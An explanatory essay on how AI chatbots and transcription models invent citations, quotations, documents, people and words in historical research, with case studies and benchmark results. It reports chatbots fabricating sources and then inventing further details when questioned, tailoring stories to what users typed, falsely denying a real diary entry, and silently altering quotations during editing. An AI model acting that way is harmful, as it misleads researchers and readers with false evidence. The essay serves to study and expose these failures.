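On 28 November 2026 Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, headed its weekly list of links, *Weekend reads* (2026), "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The headline probably refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which had appeared earlier that month. Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was Walters and Wilder's finding that 55% of citations were invented. Given the original prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, and Queen and Zou classified the finding as expired.

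Queen and Zou fit a trend to the results from all the models and call a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained in September 2026. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the label alone would still allow about one citation in nine to be false. They also note that some models still invent references. They classify hallucination in niche domains as "weakened" instead, which is probably closer to the situation with archives.

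The result seems hard to reconcile with the 35% in the biomedical study, which also comes from models released in 2026. Much of the gap may be due to the researchers' choice of models. In the biomedical study, the smallest model from each developer produced the fewest verifiable references. The tasks may also matter, because a model writing a short review can cite works that its training data covered well.

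False references in print have become more common. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). They found that one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in four large collections of papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinations.

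Smaller fields show the same rise. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny and Luxton-Reilly (2026) found three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of a leading conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, where 2.3% of papers contained at least one. They counted only references with provably false details, such as impossible page ranges. In September, Retraction Watch reported that the editors of a higher education journal had coauthored an editorial that contained fake references.

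Most of this is consistent with models having improved, because papers reach print long after their authors write them. An article from January 2026 reflects the chatbots of 2025 or earlier. Corrections take longer still. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain from the previous September. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Whose fault is it?"), the commentary's two authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identification numbers into formatted references and did not check the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The two evidently thought of the task as formatting and did not expect Copilot to invent anything.

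Research on the models has a similar delay, which makes the models look worse than they are. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. In those published in 2026, the median model was 531 days old at publication. A typical study published this month would describe a model from the middle of 2025. Queen and Zou avoided much of this delay by putting their work straight online. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, remarks that a few months of peer review would probably have made it stale.

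Many people also use free or older chatbots, or ones that do not search. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, attributes almost all fabricated references to general-purpose chatbots that do not look anything up. Growing use can also increase the number of false references even as models improve. If a model's error rate falls from 50% to 5% but people ask it for 20 times as many references, the number doubles. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes.

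Better models may reduce invented archival references less than invented book and article citations. A model can list 20 real books on a war without having any information about what is in an uncatalogued box. Good search tools can now find many published articles, but they cannot open a file that exists only on paper. The improvement in book and article citations is therefore little evidence of how models handle requests for unpublished letters, and no count comparable to Topaz's exists for those requests.

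### How a false reference spreads

Once an invented reference appears in a published paper, other people can copy it without using a chatbot. Google Scholar can make this easier because it may create an entry, labelled "CITATION", for a work it has found only in a reference list. Someone who searches for the title then sees it in a familiar index and may reasonably conclude that the work exists. If that person cites it too, the entry gains another citation and looks more credible to the next reader.

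Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, investigated one such case, a paper supposedly by Williamson and Piattoeva, who had published on related subjects but never wrote it. The reference looked like a typical hallucination, but some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a person may well have made the original mistake. Scholars have long copied references from one another without opening the sources, and chatbots now add new errors. Tay also mentions a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they pasted in ready-made reference data without checking it.

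Models themselves seem to do little of this copying. The biomedical study found that when models gave a false reference, they generally made up a new one and rarely repeated one already in the literature. But a system that searches the web could still find a false reference in a real paper and pass it on.

Invented references also distort credit. Yin found that they disproportionately name men and already prominent scholars. A reference can also be partly real. In an April feature, Nature (2026) described a citation found by a researcher named Cabanac. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 but never formally published. The citation gave the journal as *Nature*, with a DOI that did not lead to his preprint.

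Editors can limit the damage if they catch the error. After *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article that falsely cited six scholars, the journal's editor wrote to tell them. One of them, Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, told Retraction Watch for *Above and beyond* (2026) that she suspects "most hallucinated citations are never discovered".

Invented archival references could spread in the same way and would be harder to stop. The ICRC recommends using published scholarship that cites its archives accurately to find material in its holdings, which has been sound advice for decades. But if a historian takes an invented letter in B CR 212 from a chatbot and cites it in an article, a student who reads the article this winter cannot ask to see the letter, because those files are still away for scanning. The student may trust the historian and cite it too, and a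 later reader will then find two scholars citing the letter.

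## Invented quotations, documents and people

A reader who gets only a false reference from a chatbot still has to look for the document to learn what it says. If the chatbot also supplies the document's words, the reader may see no need to look. In the best-recorded cases, the person asking either already knew the material or checked the newspapers and editions that the chatbot named.

### The diary of Setsuko S.

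Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, tested three chatbots on a diary that was probably not in their training data. He teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, where his students read one paragraph of the diary. The writer, whom he calls Setsuko S., was 16 in 1944. She kept the diary as school homework while evacuated to the countryside and working in an aircraft factory. Her family printed it privately in 2019, it is not online, and the English translation is Sand's own.

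Setsuko wrote the paragraph on 20 August 1944, more than a month after US forces took the island of Saipan from Japan. That day's newspaper had a story about Japanese civilians who killed themselves at the end of the battle. An American reporter for *Time* had broken the story, the Japanese press had exaggerated it, and Setsuko dramatised it further. She ended it with the hope of becoming a woman "no weaker than" those who had died. Sand uses the paragraph to teach students to ask how people in the past knew what they knew.

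In spring 2026 a strange misquotation in a student's paper made him wonder whether a language model had acquired his translation. He asked Gemini Pro, the standard version of ChatGPT, and DeepSeek what Setsuko S. said in her diary about Saipan. DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no public record of such a diary. Gemini Pro summarised a nonexistent diary over several paragraphs, and ChatGPT gave several lines of false quotation. When he asked for sources, both invented more detail.

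The table compares Gemini Pro's answer with the real paragraph.

| | Real diary | Gemini Pro's version | Likely origin of the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Schoolgirl and factory worker | Typist for a company on Saipan | Unknown |
| Place | Shizuoka, on the Japanese mainland | Saipan, during the battle | English-language writing on Japan and Saipan, most of it about the battle |
| First line | A newspaper report about Saipan | "Now begins our cave life" | A Japanese soldier's diary, widely quoted online |
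| What she saw | Nothing of the battle | American ships filling the horizon | Probably popular accounts of the battle |
| Mood | Patriotic resolve | Pride, then disillusionment | Probably popular accounts of the battle |

Sand traced the cave line with a quick Google search. Nobody has identified the soldier, who may not have been on Saipan. The origins marked "probably" are guesses. Sand also points out that his question did not mention the battle or place the diarist on the island. She could have been a colonist there before the war or a honeymooner decades after it. The chatbots put her in the battle because most English-language sources connect Saipan with it.

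The invention also reverses what the diary is evidence of. The real Setsuko read a propaganda story far from the fighting and believed it, whereas Gemini's Setsuko watches the fighting and stops believing in the war. A student who relied on Gemini could write a competent essay on civilian disillusionment that cites a girl who expressed the opposite. Gemini Pro also called the diary "one of the most powerful civilian testimonies", and ChatGPT described it as among the most frequently cited.

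### Whose voices fill the gap

Sand calls this a lowest common denominator problem. He argues that AI flattens the historical record because it relies on the most popular sources and eliminates minority voices. By "minority" he means more than ethnic minorities, and his argument would cover any witness whose words few people have copied.

His test supports the narrower claim that the chatbots filled a gap with details from better-known sources and attributed them to Setsuko. They apparently did not have her diary, so they could not have passed it over in favour of something more popular. The false attribution is still a problem for historians, because it makes an unusual witness sound typical.

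*The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) offers better evidence that models leave out less popular material even when they have it. In June 2025 Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four omitted Indigenous practices, which mainstream environmental scholarship covers extensively. When she asked why, each supplied the missing content, so they evidently had it. She repeated the prompt on a newer model in March 2026 and got the same omission.

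Invented stories also tend to resemble one another. Dellinger (2026), in *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?*, describes a study in which Cornell researchers collected about 20,000 stories from several models. Eleven words, including "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and "Elias", appeared in 88% of the stories. The researchers had asked for fiction, and the models named in the article are small, so the result is only weak evidence about invented diaries. But if 30 students each asked a model for a lost diary, the invented diarists might well have a lot in common.

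Sand suspects that "creative hallucination" is fundamental to the design of generative AI. DeepSeek's answer in Sand's own test counts against this, as do the low hallucination rates of some of the newest models.

### A letter from Victor Hugo

The most fully documented invention is a letter in French. *Il cuculo digitale. Intelligenza artificiale e falsificazione storica* ("The digital cuckoo"; Abbattista, 2025) reproduces a long exchange with ChatGPT from February 2025, lightly edited to remove repetition. Abbattista, a retired professor of modern history at Trieste, was looking for French writers who opposed the public display of people from distant countries, a popular spectacle in nineteenth-century Europe. He asked whether Victor Hugo discussed such displays in his introduction to a guide to Paris for the Universal Exposition of 1867.

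ChatGPT answered yes, but it cited an open letter of 22 August 1867 to the American abolitionist Maria Weston Chapman ("Mary" in the transcript) instead of quoting the introduction. When asked for the original French, it produced a complete letter with a salutation, a signature and the name of the house on Guernsey where Hugo lived in exile. The letter deplores the idea of showing "dans des cages des hommes venus de loin" (men from far away in cages).

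Abbattista remarks that the letter's text alone is enough reason to doubt it. Its praise of Napoleon III, whose great duties supposedly call him to be first citizen of the universal republic, is implausible because Hugo was in exile for opposing Napoleon's seizure of power and had mocked him in *Napoléon le Petit*. Hugo also insists in the letter that the exposition hadn't displayed people, although according to ChatGPT's own summary he condemned it for doing so.

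Abbattista pretended to believe that Hugo's letter was real and asked where it had appeared. ChatGPT named the newspaper *L'Opinion Nationale* of 24 August 1867. He checked that issue and those from the surrounding days and found nothing. After a web search, ChatGPT said instead that the letter had appeared in *The Liberator*, an American abolitionist newspaper, on 8 August 1851, sixteen years before the letter's date. The letter could not have appeared there in 1867 either, because *The Liberator* had closed in 1865.

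ChatGPT then changed the letter's date to 17 June 1867, changed it back to 22 August when Abbattista objected, and cited an 1898 English edition of Hugo's correspondence as its source. Abbattista checked that edition and the French one. The only letter to Chapman was from May 1851 and was about slavery. ChatGPT finally replied that its text matched no verifiable source.

Abbattista thinks ChatGPT started from the genuine letter. It kept the writer, the recipient and the moral passion, but applied them to a subject that the letter never mentions. In the writings Abbattista checked, Hugo celebrates expositions as festivals of civilisation and never objects to human displays. ChatGPT supplied the dissenting voice that Abbattista had hoped to find, and people are least inclined to check evidence they were hoping for.

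Later in the conversation, Abbattista asked whether a historian may make up a document based on what someone probably thought. ChatGPT answered no, with good reasons, and added that it would never do so itself. Abbattista reads too much into such answers when he takes them as a sign that the model can recognise its error when prompted. ChatGPT withdrew the letter only after he had reported his failed searches, and a model that yields to a confident user might withdraw a genuine letter too. The case is still unusually useful, because Abbattista names the issues and editions he checked, so anyone can repeat his searches.

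### The Muszkat family

*Google Hallucinations* (Jakubowicz, 2026) prints another full exchange, with Gemini. Jakubowicz, an Australian sociologist, was researching wartime refugees and asked who Peter Muszkat's father was and what had happened to him. Gemini answered that he was Kurt Muszkat, a Berlin Jew whom the Nazis arrested soon after Peter's birth in 1938 and murdered in a concentration camp. It added that Peter's mother, Ilse, had escaped with the baby and eventually reached Sydney.

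Jakubowicz asked Gemini how it knew this and asked about Leopold Muszkat. Gemini dropped Kurt without comment and named Leopold as the father, whom it now described as a Polish Jew who had died in occupied Poland. Its list of evidence, headed "How This Is Known", included Yad Vashem (Israel's Holocaust memorial), the Arolsen Archives (a German archive on the victims of Nazi persecution), two Australian newspapers and the National Library of Australia.

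When Jakubowicz replied that this was untrue, Gemini withdrew the whole story, including its claim that Leopold had died in Poland during the war. Jakubowicz then mentioned that Leopold had been part owner of the Coq d'Or restaurant in Sydney and asked when Leopold died. Gemini answered that he died in Sydney in October 1967, aged 52, after surviving the Holocaust and becoming a prominent restaurateur.

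Gemini built each new version around something that Jakubowicz had just typed. It invented a death for Leopold after Jakubowicz supplied the name, and a career after he mentioned a restaurant. Follow-up questions can make invention worse in this way, so a researcher who tests a chatbot should be careful about what the questions reveal.

The list of archives is more troubling than the invented dates. All the institutions are real, and Yad Vashem and Arolsen hold records of this kind, so a reader who checks that the institutions exist will be reassured. But Gemini gave no file number, headline or date of publication. A relative could write to both archives and learn only that they had found no match. That would not prove the story false, because many victims left little trace in the records.

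Jakubowicz does not say what really happened to Leopold, so a reader can see that Gemini's answers contradict each other but can't tell whether the date in October 1967 is wrong. Abbattista's case is stronger in this respect.

### A misattributed passage and a diary entry denied

Waddington describes errors with real texts. She gave Gemini a passage from *Mein Kampf* and asked for a source analysis, a standard exercise in which a student explains who wrote a text, when and why. Gemini credited the passage to *The Future of War* by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart. It dated the passage to 1932 and interpreted it in that setting. Liddell Hart did publish a book with a similar title, *Paris, or the Future of War*, but in 1925.

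Misidentifying the author undermines the rest of a source analysis, which depends on the author's position and aims. Gemini's comments on context therefore concerned the wrong man in the wrong country. A reader who recognised the passage would have dismissed the analysis at once, and one who didn't could have checked it by searching for a distinctive sentence, since *Mein Kampf* is widely available as text.

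Her sessions with ChatGPT were about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. ChatGPT first named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author. Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. After she corrected this, ChatGPT cited a mention of the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. She checked the diary and found the entry. In a later session, ChatGPT wrote that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it gave her a link to a supposedly scholarly resource that was actually a neo-Nazi edition.

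The chatbot wrongly denied that a real entry existed, which is the opposite of the usual error of inventing one. A historian who has learned to distrust chatbots might find such a denial more believable than a reference, because it sounds cautious. If the denial had come before the correct reference, the historian in this case might never have looked for the entry.

Waddington concludes that such failures "are visible only to the people who least need the tool". This is true of the neo-Nazi edition, which she recognised from experience, but less true of the diary entry, which anyone with access to the published diary could look up. She also argues that her four types of failure, which include omissions and refusals as well as errors of this kind, are "not bugs awaiting a patch" because they recur across seven chatbots. Their recurrence shows that the problem is common to current designs,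 but the fall in invented book and article citations since 2022 suggests that developers can reduce it. Waddington still credits AI with leading her to Japanese foreign ministry records she had not known existed.

### Quotations in a printed book

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI, was published in May 2026. Within a week, Benjamin Mullin reported in the *New York Times* that it contained quotations made up by AI. NDTV, summarising his report, put the number of fabricated and misattributed quotations at more than half a dozen. The book is not a history, but the same errors could occur in any book that quotes people.

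One passage credits the technology journalist Kara Swisher with the line "The most sophisticated A.I. language model is like a mirror". Swisher told Mullin that she "never said that", according to FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026). Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here and nobody knows what to do* reports that quotations from Lisa Feldman Barrett, a professor there, were also among the suspect material. The quotation that first led Mullin to contact Rosenbaum was attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency, so no named person could deny it.

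In October, Rosenbaum (2026) himself gave a higher count in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, saying that 26 quotations failed in a book with more than 400 citations. He says AI "fixed" some quotations during editing because it "felt it could improve" them. The editors caught obvious errors, such as dead links, but some errors that read smoothly survived five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He accepts responsibility for missing them.

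This explanation is plausible for some of the quotations. A model asked to polish a page may edit the words inside quotation marks like any others, and the result will read better than most people talk. But editing can only alter an existing quotation, so it explains the Swisher line only if an earlier draft contained something she really said. Rosenbaum writes that the new edition quotes her correctly, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

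Rosenbaum had also used AI earlier in the process. In a statement that the Miami Herald printed in May, he mentioned using ChatGPT and Claude for research and writing as well as editing, as his acknowledgements had disclosed. A false quotation could have entered at any of those stages. The drafts would show whether each of the 26 once matched its source and, if so, when it changed. Either way, historians need to check a quotation against its source again after any AI edit, even if it was accurate in the first draft.

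### A forged column by Umberto Eco

Múlt-kor's *Az olasz értelmiség is bedőlt a mesterséges intelligencia Umberto Eco-cikkének* (2026) (roughly, "Italian intellectuals also fell for AI's Umberto Eco article") describes how Ciro Ascione, an Italian media researcher, used ChatGPT to fake a magazine column by Eco, the novelist and scholar who died in 2016. Ascione set out to fool people, and the image that circulated on social media copied the look of Eco's regular column in *L'Espresso*. It was dated 11 April 2010 and titled "The machine that read everything". In it, Eco seemed to foresee text generators and even the decline in quality when models train on other models' output.

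The Nobel laureate physicist Giorgio Parisi and the philosopher Luciano Floridi were among those who shared it. Italian fact-checkers at Open and BUTAC then found meaningless AI-generated marks beneath the large initial letter. They also noticed that 11 April 2010 was a Sunday, when *L'Espresso* did not come out. Ascione, who has staged online provocations since the 1990s, admitted he was behind it.

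ChatGPT helped to produce both the Eco column and the Hugo letter, and in both cases people found decisive evidence by checking the periodical. Ascione planned the Eco column, choosing an author, magazine, date and subject that would make people want to believe it and combining them in one convincing image. Nobody planned the Hugo letter, and its date and place of publication changed whenever Abbattista asked about them. Questioning a chatbot can expose such contradictions, but readers of the Eco column had only a finished page and no reason to suspect a chatbot.

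Ascione criticised commentators who blamed an evil machine for the deception instead of their own failure of analysis. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but finding the fact-checkers' second clue required no technical skill, only a calendar and the magazine's publication schedule.

### Invented people and events

When a person is invented, there may be no single newspaper or edition to check. In *Clickbaiting history*, Cushing (2026) investigated the story of Bessie Hamill, supposedly a welder at a wartime shipyard in Richmond, California, who worked out how to stop cargo ships from cracking. An anonymous YouTube channel published the story in October 2025, and the trade magazine *MetalForming* repeated it a month later. By February 2026, visitors to the national park at Richmond were asking about her, and the staff asked Cushing for help. Cushing is a former historian for the health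 care provider Kaiser Permanente, which began at the shipyards.

The shipyard newspapers, which he had digitised years earlier, are full of stories about workers' inventions and often feature women welders, but they contain nothing like Hamill's story. Neither does the oral history collection that the video lists as a source. The video also lists a 1990 article in the *Naval Engineers Journal*, but he could find only a related one from 1943.

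The scale was also wrong. According to the video's original title, Hamill's idea saved 2,500 ships from splitting in half, but a postwar investigation of 4,694 merchant ships built during the war found that only 25 had suffered a complete fracture of the main deck or bottom.

The story has no known evidence behind it, and some should exist if it were true, though this doesn't prove that no Bessie Hamill ever welded a ship. Cushing also doesn't show that AI wrote the script. Citing an apparently nonexistent article in a real journal is typical of chatbots, but people can invent references too. One blogger who had repeated the story eventually conceded that it might be "slightly mythologized" but still defended its core as "widely shared".

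Models can also invent events involving real people. Charley (2026), writing for the University of Technology Sydney, reports that Gemini credited him with several media interviews and a webinar about his book on "alternative facts". He had not given the interviews, and the webinar, for which Gemini supplied the theme "tribalism over truth", never took place. Charley could correct the record from memory, but a historian checking a similar claim about someone long dead would need the organiser's papers, which might not list every event. The invented Soviet dam disaster on the "Nyadverka River" was easier to expose, because readers can look for a river on a map.

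### Why single tests cannot give a rate

These cases show that chatbots have invented historical documents, quotations and lives, but they can't show how often, because people tend to publish the failures. Abbattista deliberately chose a subject on which the web would have little to offer, and probably wouldn't have published an article if ChatGPT had simply said it didn't know. Success stories have the same problem. Humphries reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra can research an open historical problem from start to finish. His report is important evidence of what a current model can do, but it also describes a striking result.

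Most of these tests are also single conversations, and the same chatbot can answer differently the next day, as ChatGPT did about Goebbels. DeepSeek looks like the careful chatbot in Sand's test, but DeepSeek V4 Pro had one of the highest hallucination rates in the general-knowledge figures from June 2026. Sand does not say which version he used or whether it searched the web, and he sensibly declines to generalise from its answer.

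A September 2023 audit, summarised on the research blog snurb.info, tested how chatbots represent the Holocaust, especially in Ukraine. The researchers put 333 prompts to ChatGPT, Google Bard and Bing Copilot in English, Ukrainian and Russian. In seven of the nine combinations of chatbot and language, the answers agreed with expert opinion less than half the time. Bard did better in English and Ukrainian but not in Russian, a difference that a historian testing one chatbot in one language would have missed. However, an answer can disagree with experts without containing anything invented, and these systems are now three years old.

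To usefully measure how often chatbots make errors about archival records, researchers would need to ask about many real but little-known documents, mixed with plausible ones that never existed. They would have to ask about each several times, with and without web search, and count false denials as well as inventions. False denials matter because a chatbot that always answered "I know of no such record" would do perfectly on questions like Sand's, but would never have led Waddington to the entry in Goebbels's diary.

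## Invented words in transcriptions of real documents

Even when a historian gives a model a photograph of a real document, the transcription may contain words that are not on the page. Such errors can last because people search archives through transcriptions. If a model changes a witness's name, a search for the witness will miss the document, and the transcription may read so naturally that nobody checks it against the image.

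### How a model reads a page

Older optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which turn images of text into searchable text, work mainly from shapes. Tesseract, a free program, finds the lines on a page and matches the marks to letters, with little checking of whether the result makes sense. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as words, writes its transcription a piece at a time, basing each piece on the image, the words so far and patterns from training. The image usually determines the word when the ink is clear, but where the ink has faded, or the writer used a rare name or an odd spelling, the patterns can outweigh the image and lead the model to write a more common word.

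Errors in older machine transcriptions are often obvious. Dan Cohen's newsletter Humane Ingenuity reproduces an early machine transcription of a letter in which the text begins "Cock Dec 18 1850" and continues "Ale gres in the usual Monotonous way". A reader would probably check the letter before quoting that. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025, gave the place as Cork.

Errors by newer models can be harder to spot. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model built for reading documents, on a page with scrambled words. The model turned "ayreadl" into "already", which at least recovers the original word. But it turned "eepetadr", a scramble of "repeated", into "expected", which was neither on the page nor in the original text.

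Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind on 15 systems in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, changing about 5% of the characters on each printed page. When the traditional programs Tesseract and docTR misread a scrambled English word, they never restored the original. GPT-5.4-mini restored the original in 24% of such errors, and olmOCR-2, a model specialized for documents, did so in 59%. Gemini 3 Flash never restored a word, so a model with a strong command of language does not have to replace what is printed on the page.

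A closer study of one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, found that it restored 4.9% of scrambled words. The rate reached 10% for words of six letters and was zero for words of eight or more. Scrambling also raised the error rate on the untouched words around them, from 0.4% to 2.9%. If real misspellings have the same effect, a poor speller's letter could be transcribed less accurately throughout. However, the study used clean printed pages, not manuscripts.

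Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues found a similar contrast with Ancient Greek and Arabic text in *Reading or Guessing?* (2026). When they garbled the letters, the error rates of all five vision-language models rose by more than 10 percentage points, while those of two traditional programs rose by at most about 6. They caution that the models may just perform poorly on unfamiliar letter sequences. On ordinary scans of old editions, the type of software mattered less than its training. Kraken, a traditional program trained on similar books, did best overall, while Tesseract, another traditional program, did worse than most of the models.

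### What an error rate leaves out

Researchers score a transcription by comparing it with a correct one. The character error rate (CER) is

CER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong characters, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation for words. Either can exceed 100% if a model adds enough text.

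For example, an invented line from a merchant's ledger might read "John Marsh, 6 gallons rum at 4s per gallon, £1 4s, not paid". This line has 59 characters, including spaces, and 13 words.

| Change in the transcription | CER | WER | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marsh" becomes "March" | 1.7% | 7.7% | Another man owes the money |
| "£1 4s" becomes "£1 9s" | 1.7% | 7.7% | The debt grows by five shillings |
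| "not paid" becomes "now paid" | 1.7% | 7.7% | The debt disappears |
| All three commas disappear | 5.1% | 23.1% | None |

The line without commas has the worst score, though it is the only harmless version. On a page of 1,500 characters, the three serious changes together would produce a character error rate of just 0.2%.

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) found invented words in language models' transcriptions of 175 pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most of the pages were typewritten, and all were scanned from microfilm. Qwen 3.6, the best model, had a median character error rate (CER) of 1.7%, against 5.7% for docTR, the best traditional program. But when the researchers read the transcriptions, they found that models had swapped one person's name for another's and one country for another, usually where the typing was clearly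 legible. Models also added names to lists. Historians and human rights investigators use such archives to identify victims, so an added name could do harm.

The median CER also doesn't reflect the few pages on which Qwen 3.6 did very badly, which raised its mean CER to 11.2%. Some models left out large parts of a page or repeated the same fragment many times, which a reader would at least notice. Gardella and colleagues do not count the swapped names, so their examples show that the error occurs but not how often. For privacy reasons, they tested only models they could run on their own computers, which excluded the strongest commercial ones.

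### Handwriting

The best results for handwriting come from Humphries and Leddy (2025), in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*. They ran Gemini 3 Pro ten times on a set of 50 English-language manuscripts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, about 10,000 words in total. When every difference counted as an error, the model had a character error rate (CER) of 1.67% and a word error rate (WER) of 4.42%. The rates fell to 0.69% and 1.33% when differences in punctuation, capitalization and ambiguous or illegible text were excluded. On the strict measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a CER of 4.28% and OpenAI's model had a CER of 16.81%.

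Humphries reports that hallucinations, which he defines as insertions or replacements not derived from the text, were "entirely absent". He counted 20 genuine errors in 10,040 words, such as "these" for "those". Gardella and colleagues define hallucination more broadly, as any plausible text that the image does not support. A silently corrected misspelling could count under their definition, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means. The lower rates also leave out readings of illegible text, which an editor would want to see because a model is most likely to guess there.

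Humphries and Leddy found that 61% of Gemini's errors changed the text to something statistically more likely, mostly by standardising spelling, capitals or punctuation. Names and numbers accounted for only 6%, but these are often what a historian is looking for. The surrounding words seldom show whether a writer meant 1765 or 1766.

Others have also had good results. The documentary editor who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for American University calls that model's successor "really good". One reader of Humphries's post agreed that Gemini was the best option for handwriting but warned that it could skip whole lines and substitute words.

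Models transcribe harder material less accurately. On medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, *ATHAAR* (2026) found that general models such as Gemini 3 Flash did best but did much worse as the script grew more complex, while models trained for the task invented or omitted words. *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 made up historically plausible passages when they lost track of a story in the complicated layout of 1940s Chinese newspapers. Accuracy also varies widely by language. In *CHURRO* (2025), a combination of Microsoft's Azure OCR and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68 out of 100 for similarity to the correct text on Italian handwriting and 6 on Japanese. Specialised tools are still improving. The transcription platform Transkribus says its latest model makes about 47% fewer character errors than the previous one (Prokop, *Introducing Text Titan II*, 2026).

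Omission may be a bigger problem than invention in some archives. Sanjurjo (2026), in *The Machine's Silences*, describes a year of reading registers from the royal prison of colonial Havana with an AI model. The model was mostly accurate but tended to omit details, such as a marginal note, a second offence, or the line recording a prisoner's death. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro also omitted a priority claim from a German patent.

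Sanjurjo argues that an invented detail is obvious to anyone who checks, but an omission goes unnoticed unless someone looks for it. Someone who looks up each transcribed word in the image will catch an added name but can easily pass over a missing line. To find the missing line, they have to go through the image and look for each part of it in the transcription.

### Modern spelling and false archaism

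Silent modernisation matters because historians use spelling as evidence of a writer's schooling, region or period. *Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography* (2025) tested a model on Estonian-German dictionaries of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The model read the German well but tended to modernise the spelling. The character error rate for the Estonian headwords averaged 42%, partly because the model put text in the wrong fields. Even so, 41% of the entries needed no correction, and editing the output was much faster than typing the dictionaries from scratch.

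Models can also make a text look too old. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested 12 models on 1,029 pages of eighteenth-century Russian print. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the fewest errors, with a character error rate of 3.4%. But models often inserted medieval letters that Peter the Great's reforms had removed from the type used in these texts, and GPT-4o did so in 59% of its files. A linguist who counted those letters could conclude that the reform took hold decades later than it did.

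The instructions may have contributed. Levchenko's simplest prompt told the models to preserve "the original Old Russian orthography", which could have led them to produce letters older than the book. None of the models she tested is current, so researchers would need to repeat the test to find out whether newer ones do this.

### Whether models follow editors' rules

Editors use conventions to separate their own guesses from the text. A diplomatic transcription reproduces the document as written, including its spelling, abbreviations, line breaks and mistakes. Square brackets usually mark the editor's additions. "John M[arsh]" means that the editor supplied the last four letters, "[Marsh?]" that the reading is doubtful, and "[illegible]" that the editor could not read the word. Readers who see any of these marks know to check the original before relying on the name.

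Models only partly follow instructions not to invent text. Gardella and colleagues told the models they tested not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where they could not read the document. On one patch of microfilm with no readable text, most models wrote plausible words anyway. The words differed from model to model, which suggests that they did not come from the image. Humphries and Leddy's prompt gave no instruction for unreadable words, so their test does not show whether Gemini would mark them.

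Telling a model to keep the original spelling works better. Humphries estimates that Gemini 3 Pro leaves old spelling and capitals uncorrected 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues told two small models not to correct anything. This cut the extra errors from altered text by roughly 30% to 50%, but slightly increased errors on ordinary text.

Editors mark uncertain readings with a bracketed question mark, but a model normally presents every word as equally certain. Mattingly (2026), in *Where the Readings Disagree*, built an app that transcribes a page five times and colours the words on which the results differ. This shows an editor where to start checking, but it will miss any error that the model makes every time, which may well include habitual modernisations.

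Some projects have a second model clean up a transcription without access to the image. In Levchenko's test this made the results worse. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that it significantly helped four of seven systems on Greek and harmed six of seven on Arabic. A cleaned text can still be useful for searching. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) favours linguistic accuracy over a fully diplomatic text for that reason, but also stresses that a primary source's content should be preserved.

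Translation is another step at which a model can cover a gap in the text with plausible wording, and the reader of a translation can't see the original spelling. *When Simpler Is Better* (2026), a study of medieval Latin manuscripts, warns that hallucinations in fragmentary or rare texts could seriously mislead historians, but it doesn't measure that risk.

### Words that nobody said

Speech recognition has the same problem, which affects oral history. In the best-known study, from 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. The clips came from a collection of recordings for the study of aphasia, a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% were harmful, for example because they added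 violence or false associations. At the same rate, an interview split into 300 clips would have invented text in about three of them.

The rate of invented words was higher for speakers with longer pauses. People recalling a painful event may pause for a long time, and an interviewer may treat the silence as part of the testimony. A transcript that replaced the silence with a fluent sentence would attribute to the witness something they never said.

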